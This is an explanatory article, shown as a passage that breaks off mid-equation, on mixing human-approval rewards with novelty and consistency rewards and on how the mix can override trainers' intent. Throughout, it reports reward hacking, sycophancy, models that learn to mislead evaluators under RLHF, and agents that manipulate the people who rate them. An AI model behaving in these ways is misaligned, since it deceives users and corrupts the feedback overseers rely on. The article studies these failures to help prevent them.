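# Training agents on human approval mixed with novelty and consistency rewards, and how the mixture can override human intent

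## Approval, novelty and consistency as training signals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. Designers can write a rule that computes the reward for some tasks, but nobody has a satisfactory rule for others, such as holding a helpful conversation, so developers derive the reward from human judgement instead. Some developers also add rewards that the agent generates from its own experience, such as a bonus for encountering something new or for giving answers that agree with one another. An agent trained on both kinds of reward can end up pursuing the self-generated ones at the expense of what its trainers wanted.

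Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to tutor pupils who preferred either a lecture or hands-on activities. The pupils were also language models, each instructed to favour one style, and the tutor was not told which. In this example, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the tutor's next message. The pupil then replies, which creates a new state. The policy gives a probability to every message the tutor might write in each state, and training adjusts those probabilities.

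Since one lesson contains many messages, what counts is the total reward over the lesson, or return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after message $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent considers only the next reward, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight (Yuan, 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the tutor's only reward is a rating of 1 after its fifth message, the return at the start of the lesson is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The best policy has the highest expected return, averaged over the pupils and replies the tutor may meet.

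Wan and colleagues trained their tutor with two rewards. A model of human-style ratings scored the whole conversation at its end. After each turn, a separate classifier predicted the pupil's preferred style, and the tutor received a bonus based on how good the prediction was, multiplied by 9.0. Neither ratings nor any test of the pupil's learning affected that bonus.

### From human comparisons to a reward

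The usual way to turn judgement into reward starts with comparisons. A rater looks at two replies to the same prompt, or two clips of a robot's behaviour, and picks the better one. Developers then fit a neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

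where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores the network gives the two replies. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that raters choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent, so the formula leaves room for raters who disagree or slip. To fit the network, developers adjust it until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log P$ over the recorded pairs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the same formula for whole sequences of behaviour, with the return in place of a single score.

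Only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 4 therefore means something only when compared with another reply's score.

The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, which supply the approval signal. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert explains that in its standard form for language models, the policy gives one reply to one prompt and receives one score for the whole reply, with no discounting. The tutor's lesson is more complex because it has several messages, each of which changes what the pupil says next.

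If training did nothing but push the scores up, the policy would sooner or later find replies that the reward model overrates. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) because of a quirk in the reward model. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage of training:

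$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. The multiplier $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In practice, each token the policy writes receives a penalty of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the penalty is about $1.39\beta$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward model's score, by contrast, usually arrives once, at the end of the reply. Most RLHF systems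 as of 2026 use some version of the KL penalty, according to Lambert.

The objective has an exact solution, at least for an idealised policy that can represent any distribution over replies, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and one scores higher by $\beta$, the policy produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other. The penalty doesn't depend on what people want, so it limits how far mistakes in the scores can move the policy and limits real improvement in the same way.

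### Why add rewards that no human gives

Human approval data is scarce. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for RLHF, used comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and that was for one model in one round. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that good labels are too expensive to collect at scale and that reward models are often biased on open-ended reasoning. They instead use a consistency reward, given to a language model when the steps of its reasoning point steadily towards its own final answer, which requires neither raters nor an answer key. Consistency is a proxy for correctness, and a model can be consistent but badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem would satisfy a scheme that rewards the majority answer.

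Approval also arrives late. The tutor's rating comes after the last message and gives little information about which earlier message earned it. Wan and colleagues add that if one type of pupil is more common in the training data, a policy that suits that type already does fairly well, so the tutor has little reason to try a question that would reveal the other type. Yuan illustrates the general problem with a gambler at a row of slot machines who, after a few pulls, permanently settles on whichever machine has paid best. A novelty reward, given for situations that are new, surprising or informative to the agent, gives it a reason to keep trying other options before it has received any approval.

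The third complaint is that training on approval makes a model's output less varied. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) had models write ten replies to each instruction and measured the share of distinct word sequences in them. For summaries by Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the share fell from 0.404 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) to 0.213 after RLHF. On a general instruction-following dataset, the same model's share fell only from 0.186 to 0.169, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the task.

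It is less clear how much of this is due to training on approval. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training on 15 tasks. One line of models, fine-tuned on reasoning traces from just two teacher models, lost 62 per cent of its original diversity of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and only another 4 points during preference training. A second line, fine-tuned on more varied examples, lost 38 per cent and then 23 points. Preference training can clearly narrow a model, but supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity in both lines. Not all of the loss is harmful. On a programming benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of it to the disappearance of wrong answers, though on a test of following precise instructions, more than 80 per cent of it remained among the correct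 answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising expected return, which favours concentrating on a few outcomes even when many are acceptable. If so, a better reward model would not restore the variety.

Each intrinsic reward enters the sum with its own multiplier, or weight:

$$r_{\text{mixed}} = r_{\text{approval}} + w_N\, r_{\text{novelty}} + w_C\, r_{\text{consistency}}$$

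Real systems usually leave out part of this mixture. Sun and colleagues combine approval, including the drift penalty, with a weighted novelty reward computed for each token. Zhang and colleagues combine consistency with a curiosity bonus and don't use approval. They added the bonus partly because a model's answers tend to become more alike during training, which leaves their consistency measure with no differing answers to compare. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from images, adds its bonus directly to the task reward, in effect with a weight of 1.

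If neither signal has been rescaled, the comparison formula shows how strong a human preference the weighted bonus can override. Suppose the weighted bonus for one reply exceeds that for another by 1. The mixed reward then favours the first reply unless raters prefer the second more than 73 per cent of the time, so it would override a two-to-one preference for the second.

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* uses "intrinsic" in a different sense, for moral values that designers write into the reward by hand. An intrinsic reward in the sense above contains no human judgement.

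### Approval and intent differ before anything is added

Human intent is what the people training the agent want it to do. The approval signal reflects that intent indirectly, because raters report a preference and a reward model then imitates the raters. The tutor example already shows a gap between approval and intent. The tutor was meant to suit its particular pupil, but its reward model had no information about which style that pupil preferred, so it could not distinguish a lesson that suited this pupil from one that would suit the average pupil. A more direct measure does not settle the matter. *The Assistance Dilemma*, a 2026 study of tutors rewarded for what a simulated pupil learns, found that whether such a reward favours teaching over simply telling the answer depends on how one measures learning. It also found that the reward gave no incentive for encouragement or rapport.

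On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the changes were made together, the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. However, a small trial before launch had suggested that users liked the new version, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy.

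Shapira and colleagues explain how training on human approval can make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If raters lean towards agreement, the reward model can come to score agreeing replies higher on average than corrections, and then even light training on its scores raises the rate of agreement. If corrections score higher on average, light training lowers that rate. Heavier training is less predictable, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can raise the rate even when corrections score higher on average. The effect disappears when the reference model already agrees almost every time or corrects almost every time. Reward models that favoured agreement were common in their experiments.

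*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward as written but fails at what the reward was meant to measure, and it can happen without any intrinsic reward. When the researchers instead trained models on a reward that tracked correctness, answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, many evaluators marked themselves unsure because that reward had not trained the models to give convincing explanations.

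### What override can mean

An intrinsic reward overrides human intent when it makes the agent act against what its trainers want. This can happen in four ways, which need different remedies.

The policy that maximizes the combined reward may differ from the one that maximizes approval alone. Suppose the reward model gives a patient explanation 1.0 and an odd, unexpected question 0.7, while the novelty reward gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The explanation scores higher at a novelty weight of 0.5 (1.05 to 0.95), but the question scores higher at a weight of 1 (1.2 to 1.1). This can happen even if the reward model is perfectly accurate, because the trainers gave novelty too much weight. In this example, any weight below 0.75 keeps the explanation ahead.

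The novelty bonus may also push the policy towards replies unlike those the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable and some will be too high. Once the policy has found an overrated reply, the approval term itself rewards it, so reducing or removing the bonus may change little.

A third possibility is that an agent learns a skill from one reward and uses it to exploit another. For example, a tutor that earns a bonus for learning about its pupils should become good at reading people. If the ratings happen to reward flattery, the tutor can use that skill to work out which flattery will work on each pupil, which it might never have learned from the ratings alone. Each reward could look harmless when tested separately.

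Finally, the agent may steer the person who judges it. Kaufmann and colleagues list this among the disputed dangers of ordinary RLHF, because an agent might gain by manipulating people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. An intrinsic reward can add a further motive. For example, a tutor rewarded for being certain what type of pupil it is teaching can earn that reward by understanding the pupil, but also by influencing the pupil to be easier to classify. Wan and colleagues saw one version of their tutor push lessons towards a single type in roughly this way. Collecting more ratings is a poor remedy, because the agent has already influenced the people who would supply them.

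## How novelty rewards are computed and whether they fade

A novelty reward can outweigh approval only while it is large enough to change which behaviour earns the most. Some novelty rewards shrink as the agent gains experience, and others can stay the same size throughout training, depending mainly on how the designer measures novelty. Researchers developed the main measures for agents in mazes and video games, which may give no other reward for a long time.

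### Five ways to measure novelty

The simplest measure counts visits. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

A robot exploring a building then earns 1 on its first visit to a room, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used a bonus that shrinks at this rate in 2008 to prove guarantees about how efficiently an agent learns. Counting breaks down when the state is a camera image or a conversation, because almost every state then occurs only once. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they inferred from a model that assigns a probability to every observation. If the model gives an image probability $\rho$ before the agent sees it and $\rho'$ straight afterwards, the pseudo-count is

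$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If a density model's probability for an image rises from 0.02 to 0.03 after the model trains on that image once more, the image's pseudo-count is about 2, as if the agent had seen it about twice before. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. An image the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

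Another measure is the agent's error in predicting the next state. A network $f$ learns to predict what will follow from the current state and action, and the agent's reward is the size of the mistake:

$$r = \lVert f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ converts a state into a shorter list of numbers, called features. A robot that pushes a wall panel and finds that it is a door earns a large reward, which shrinks once the network has learned that the panel opens. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues revived the idea for modern neural networks in 2017. Their features come from a network that learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, so the features tend to capture the parts of a scene that the agent can affect. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues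 (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. With features of Pathak's kind, the agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of 48 Atari games, although they were not trained on the game score.

Two months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. A target network $f$ with random weights that never change turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat{f}$ learns to reproduce those numbers for the states that the agent visits:

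$$r = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The numbers the robot's network learns to predict are arbitrary, but its prediction error is small in a corridor the robot has crossed many times and large in a room it has never entered. Burda and colleagues tested this error as a bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are hard to find. Agents trained on the bonus alone found most of the rooms on the first level. They scored best when they picked up objects, but they stopped doing so once it became repetitive and the bonus for it shrank.

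Information gain measures how much an observation teaches the agent about the rules of its environment. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible rules, $\theta$, and updates it after every observation. With $D$ standing for its earlier experience and $s'$ for the new state, the reward is the divergence between its beliefs after and before:

$$r = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D, s') \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big)$$

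Rein Houthooft and colleagues first used information gain as a bonus for agents with neural networks in 2016. The agent can also estimate the gain before it acts, by taking the entropy (uncertainty, in bits) of its averaged prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the predictions that each possible rule makes. Suppose a robot considers two rules equally likely, that a switch always turns on a light and that it never does. The averaged prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each rule's prediction is certain, with an entropy of 0 bits, so pressing the switch is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both rules instead predict that the light comes on at random half the time, pressing the switch is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

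State entropy, the last of the five, measures how evenly the agent spreads its time. If $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, the entropy is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s) \log_2 d(s)$$

A robot that divides its time equally between four rooms scores 2 bits, and one that stays in a single room scores 0. Elad Hazan and colleagues studied this objective in 2019, and Younggyo Seo and colleagues turned it into a reward for individual states in 2021. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, give that reward as

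$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(\lVert e - e_i \rVert + 1\big)$$

where $e$ is a fixed random network's description of the state and $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the most similar descriptions on record. A state unlike any of its neighbours earns more.

### The noisy television

An agent that earns reward from prediction errors will seek out things it cannot predict, and some things are impossible to predict. The standard example is a television showing static. Every frame produces another error, so the agent can stand in front of the screen and collect reward indefinitely. Schmidhuber's work ran into this problem almost at once. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy to 1991. The remedy was to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself.

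A bonus for prediction error mistakenly treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience and disappears with more of it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains. Somebody who flips a bent coin a thousand times learns its bias quite precisely but still cannot reliably predict the next flip, so the prediction-error bonus for the coin never reaches zero. A count bonus does shrink with each flip, provided that the agent recognises the coin as the same state each time. If it counts raw images, every frame of static is a new state and earns the bonus for a first visit.

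Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent press a button to switch the screen to a random image. With the television there, agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, although some got there eventually. Pathak's features tend to leave out things the agent cannot affect, so they protect against a television that plays by itself. They help little here, because the agent's own button press changes the image.

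The random target network avoids part of the problem because the correct answer for a given picture is always the same, so randomness in the world cannot make that answer unpredictable. However, a screen that keeps producing unfamiliar pictures still gives the second network inputs it has not trained on. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) instead trained five networks on different samples of the agent's experience and rewarded the agent for the variance of their predictions. On a random event, all five eventually predict the average outcome, so the variance falls even though every prediction is wrong. The paper tested this with images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both.

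Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to Schmidhuber's remedy in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. One of their networks predicts the next state. Another estimates how large the first network's error was before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They compared several bonuses on a simulated car in a valley. They gave the agent an extra control that, whenever set above zero, froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent reached.

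| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error on a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Next-state error, Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Coverage with next-state error collapsed under noise, as the theory predicts. Disagreement also covered much less ground with noise than without it. The difference between the top two methods under noise is less clear, because Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times and the results of their own method varied widely. Part of every method's loss is unrelated to attraction to randomness, since an agent that set the extra control at random would also spend many of its steps frozen.

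### Bonuses that vanish and bonuses that do not

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that information gain falls to zero as experience accumulates. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not exclude the environment's true rules and that enough data would distinguish them from false ones. As the bonus disappears, the agent's value for each state converges to what it would be without the bonus. They note that prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment, where a lasting bonus may bias the policy away from the task.

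The guarantee says that the bonus vanishes eventually, which may be later than the end of training. For one class of smooth environments, Caron and colleagues give the rate of decline as

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the states and actions, and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly outcomes depend on them. A count bonus halves when the number of visits quadruples. At the rate above, halving takes 16 times as much experience if $d/\alpha$ is 2 and 1,024 times as much if it is 8. An agent that seeks out informative experience may do better, since the rate describes one that collects data passively.

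Neural networks follow these patterns only roughly. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the random-network bonus is uneven across states at the start of training and becomes inconsistent again after many updates to the predicting network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target with random draws from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus converges. The calculation assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states.

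State entropy does not depend on what the agent has learned. The robot that has visited its four rooms evenly for years still scores 2 bits.

Some designers keep the bonus from fading, because an agent whose bonus has run out may stop before it finds anything useful. Yuan treats vanishing bonuses as a problem and credits the RIDE method with overcoming it. RIDE rewards the agent for actions that greatly change its state, but reduces the reward the more often the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. The count restarts with every episode, so a room that the robot has entered a thousand times counts as new again in the next one. Never Give Up, a method from 2020, also counts visits within an episode, and it was the first to score on the Atari game Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-made features.

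Rescaling can also undo the fading. Burda and colleagues divided their random-network bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns varied, to keep it on a consistent scale. To the extent that this estimate falls with the bonus, the division offsets the decline.

### Where the best policies explore badly

Even a bonus that fades on schedule can send the agent to the wrong experiences first. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, set out a test for this that applies to any reward. They compare two policies by asking whether the record of one could stand in for the record of the other. Take policies A and B, and a set of possible worlds that the agent cannot yet tell apart. A procedure $G$ receives A's record, without being told which world produced it, and tries to generate a record that looks like B's. Its error is

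$$\delta = \inf_G \, \sup_Q \, d_{TV}\big(G(A_Q), B_Q\big)$$

where $A_Q$ and $B_Q$ are the distributions of the two records in world $Q$, and $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The formula takes the best procedure and judges it in its worst world. A explores at least as well as B if letting A run long enough brings the error as close to zero as desired, for a record of B's of any fixed length. If the reverse fails, A strictly dominates B.

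Their main environment is a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses either to inspect the machine or to play with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it is never told whether the alarm will ring, but the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent controls with two buttons, in a colour set by a fair coin flip. The agent can hear the alarm in both cases, and it knows exactly how the display works.

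Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can simulate the display's output and copy the alarm record from its own. An agent that played cannot work out the missing answer, because silence up to any finite time is compatible with both a later alarm and no alarm. The best it can do is guess, with an error of one half.

With a count bonus based on pseudo-counts, every best policy over 64 steps or more skips the inspection. The bonus for each reading fades as intended, but an agent that inspects sees the same blank reading almost every time, while an agent that plays spreads its visits over more readings and so earns more in total. Over 1,000 steps, the bounds that Viteri and colleagues derive put the total bonus at no more than about 65 for an inspecting agent and at least about 85 for a playing agent.

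Rewarding prediction error fails for the reason the television example suggests, even when the forecaster makes no avoidable mistakes. Viteri and colleagues define the reward as surprise, $-\log_2$ of the probability that an ideal forecaster gave to the observation. The agent earns 1 bit every time it reads the display's colour, and this reward never fades. For every discount factor below 1, the best policies are exactly those that never inspect.

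Empowerment rewards control instead of novelty. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the greatest influence, in bits, that a sequence of the agent's actions could have on a later observation:

$$\max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(a_1, \dots, a_n;\, o_n)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the observation $o_n$ reduces uncertainty about the actions. The two buttons give the playing agent 1 bit of influence over each display reading, and inspecting turns the display off, so the best policies again never inspect.

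Information gain fails in a much narrower sense. It favours inspection for any finite number of steps and any discount factor below 1. All policies tie, at 2 bits each, only when the designer sums the reward over an infinite future without discounting. An agent that plays and hears nothing for long enough becomes almost sure that the alarm will never ring, so on average it gains as much information in total as one that inspects at the start. State entropy fails in a separate three-state example, where one action reveals an unknown fact and another leads to a random state. Every policy that maximises entropy takes the action that leads to the random state.

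Viteri and colleagues also prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some initial probability, total undiscounted information gain rises with every strict improvement in exploration. The same holds for the Brier reward, which is the squared change in the agent's beliefs, but it does not hold for every measure of changing beliefs. In an example with four unknown bits, a reward equal to the absolute change in beliefs gives 1.875 for learning all four at once but 3 for learning only three of them one at a time.

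With infinitely many possible worlds, information gain still succeeds if each world has positive probability, the initial uncertainty is finite, and the set of worlds is compact. Compact means that every sequence of worlds in the set has a subsequence that converges to a world in the set. The alarm example isn't compact because, as the delay grows, the worlds approach one outside the set, in which inspection is supposed to lead to an alarm that never comes.

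These results concern the best policy for each reward, and a trained agent may never reach that policy. The alarm example also depends on a choice the agent cannot undo. The prediction-error result is the most worrying in practice because it requires only a source of randomness that the agent can keep watching.

### A temporary or a permanent rival to approval

Suppose the approval signal favours the behaviour people want over some odd alternative by 1 point each time. If the alternative also earns a count bonus with a weight of 5, it is more rewarding for its first 24 visits, after which the bonus, $5/\sqrt{N}$, no longer exceeds 1. A stronger preference or a lower weight shortens that period. If the alternative instead earns a prediction-error bonus from pure randomness, worth 1.5 after weighting, it remains more rewarding however long training lasts.

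Designers can force any bonus to fade by shrinking its weight. Yuan and colleagues multiply the weight by a constant slightly below 1 at every step. The bonus then fades even with a noisy television, but the designer has to guess in advance how long the agent needs to explore.

A temporary bonus can still last a long time, because it fades separately for each state. If a thousand odd alternatives are each attractive for 24 visits, the bonus outweighs approval 24,000 times, and a language model has a practically unlimited supply of new conversations. Users are also hard to predict. An AI tutor rewarded for what it learns about a pupil's preferred style earns nothing more once it is sure of that style, but one rewarded for failing to predict the pupil's next message would gain from provoking erratic replies in every lesson, just as it would gain from watching random noise on a television.

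## How consistency rewards are computed and what they reinforce

A consistency reward makes a language model more likely to give the answers it already favours. This is nearly the opposite of a novelty reward, which draws an agent towards unfamiliar situations. Some consistency rewards measure how confident the model is while it writes a single answer, and others measure how far several answers to the same question agree. Most experiments have used mathematics problems with known answers, so that researchers can check afterwards how the reward affected accuracy.

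### Confidence in a single answer

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The more the probability concentrates on a few tokens, the more confident the model is. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) expresses four confidence rewards in one formula:

$$r(x,y) = f\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(p_t, y_t)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution just before it writes token $y_t$. The function $g$ measures confidence at one position, and $f$ rescales the average. One choice for $g$ is negative entropy, which gives

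$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, calculated as for state entropy but with natural logarithms. The reward reaches its maximum, zero, when the model gives a single token all the probability at every position. Self-certainty instead measures how far the model is from $U$, the distribution that gives every token the same probability:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

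The entropy reward and self-certainty can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. At one position the model gives one token a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.03 each, and at another it gives two tokens 0.499 each and the others 0.001 each. The entropy reward is higher at the first position, where entropy is lower (0.40 against 0.71). Self-certainty is higher at the second (2.42 against 1.27), because it averages over the whole vocabulary and so depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. A model can therefore get a high self-certainty reward while splitting its probability almost evenly between two tokens.

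Other confidence rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, and it favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give about 0.00003. Averaging the log probabilities removes that bias but favours padding. If a ten-token answer averages −0.5 per token and the model then repeats itself for ninety tokens that it is almost sure of, the average rises to about −0.05.

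The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for rewarding a model for low entropy, or high confidence. The starting model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question.

### Agreement among several answers

The simplest agreement reward is a vote. The model answers the same question $N$ times, and every response that reaches the most common final answer earns 1:

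$$r(x, y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most frequent of } a_1, \dots, a_N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in response $y_i$. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced this reward in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. If 7 of 16 responses give 12, 5 give 15 and the rest vary, the seven earn 1 and the others earn 0. The literature calls this majority voting, but the most common answer wins even without an absolute majority.

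A softer version sets each response's reward to the share of the other responses that agree with it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses this version alongside the vote. In the example, each response that gives 12 earns 6/15, or 0.40, and each that gives 15 earns 4/15, or about 0.27. Other variants group answers by meaning or collect a second set of votes on a rephrased question.

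All of these need answers that a program can compare. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this requirement suits mathematics far better than general tasks. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.) Confidence rewards don't have this limit because any text has token probabilities.

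### The case for confidence: Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, made self-certainty the only reward in a method they called Intuitor. For each mathematics problem the model wrote seven answers, and the method scored each one against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u_1, \dots, u_7)}{\text{std}(u_1, \dots, u_7)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the self-certainty of answer $i$. Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, with a mild penalty for drifting from the starting model. This is an existing algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with self-certainty in place of the usual check for a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved after training with each reward on about 7,500 problems.

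| Training reward | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, which the model trained on, rewarding self-certainty produced most of the gain that rewarding true answers did. On programming, which it didn't train on, rewarding self-certainty worked better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the longer explanations the model wrote before its code. Results were similar for versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

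Some of the improvement came from the model using ability it already had. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 0.2 per cent of the school problems because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After Intuitor it solved 71.1 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent when trained with true answers. The runs were also short, at 58 updates for the two smaller models, so they give little evidence of what happens if training continues.

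Zhao and colleagues found that when they scored confidence with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned at around the hundredth update to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score but made its answers much longer and destroyed its accuracy. Scoring with the current model avoided the problem. When they used an entropy reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. The accuracy of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 stayed near zero, probably because the model had not learned the chat format and so produced no good answers to reinforce.

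A model trained on an equal mix of self-certainty and true answers solved 81.7 per cent of the school problems and 63.2 per cent of the competition problems, against 83.6 and 63.6 per cent for one trained on true answers alone. The second difference is two problems out of 500, so it is safer to conclude that the mixture brought no benefit. Training for one pass through the data on self-certainty and then one on true answers did better on the competition problems than two passes on true answers (67.2 against 64.4 per cent).

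### Convergence on the first majority

He and colleagues analysed what majority voting does when training goes on. They start from the same exact solution as for RLHF, which multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Since a vote gives either 1 or 0, responses with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and the rest gain nothing. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives the majority answer in round $k$, a full update produces

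$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p_k)}$$

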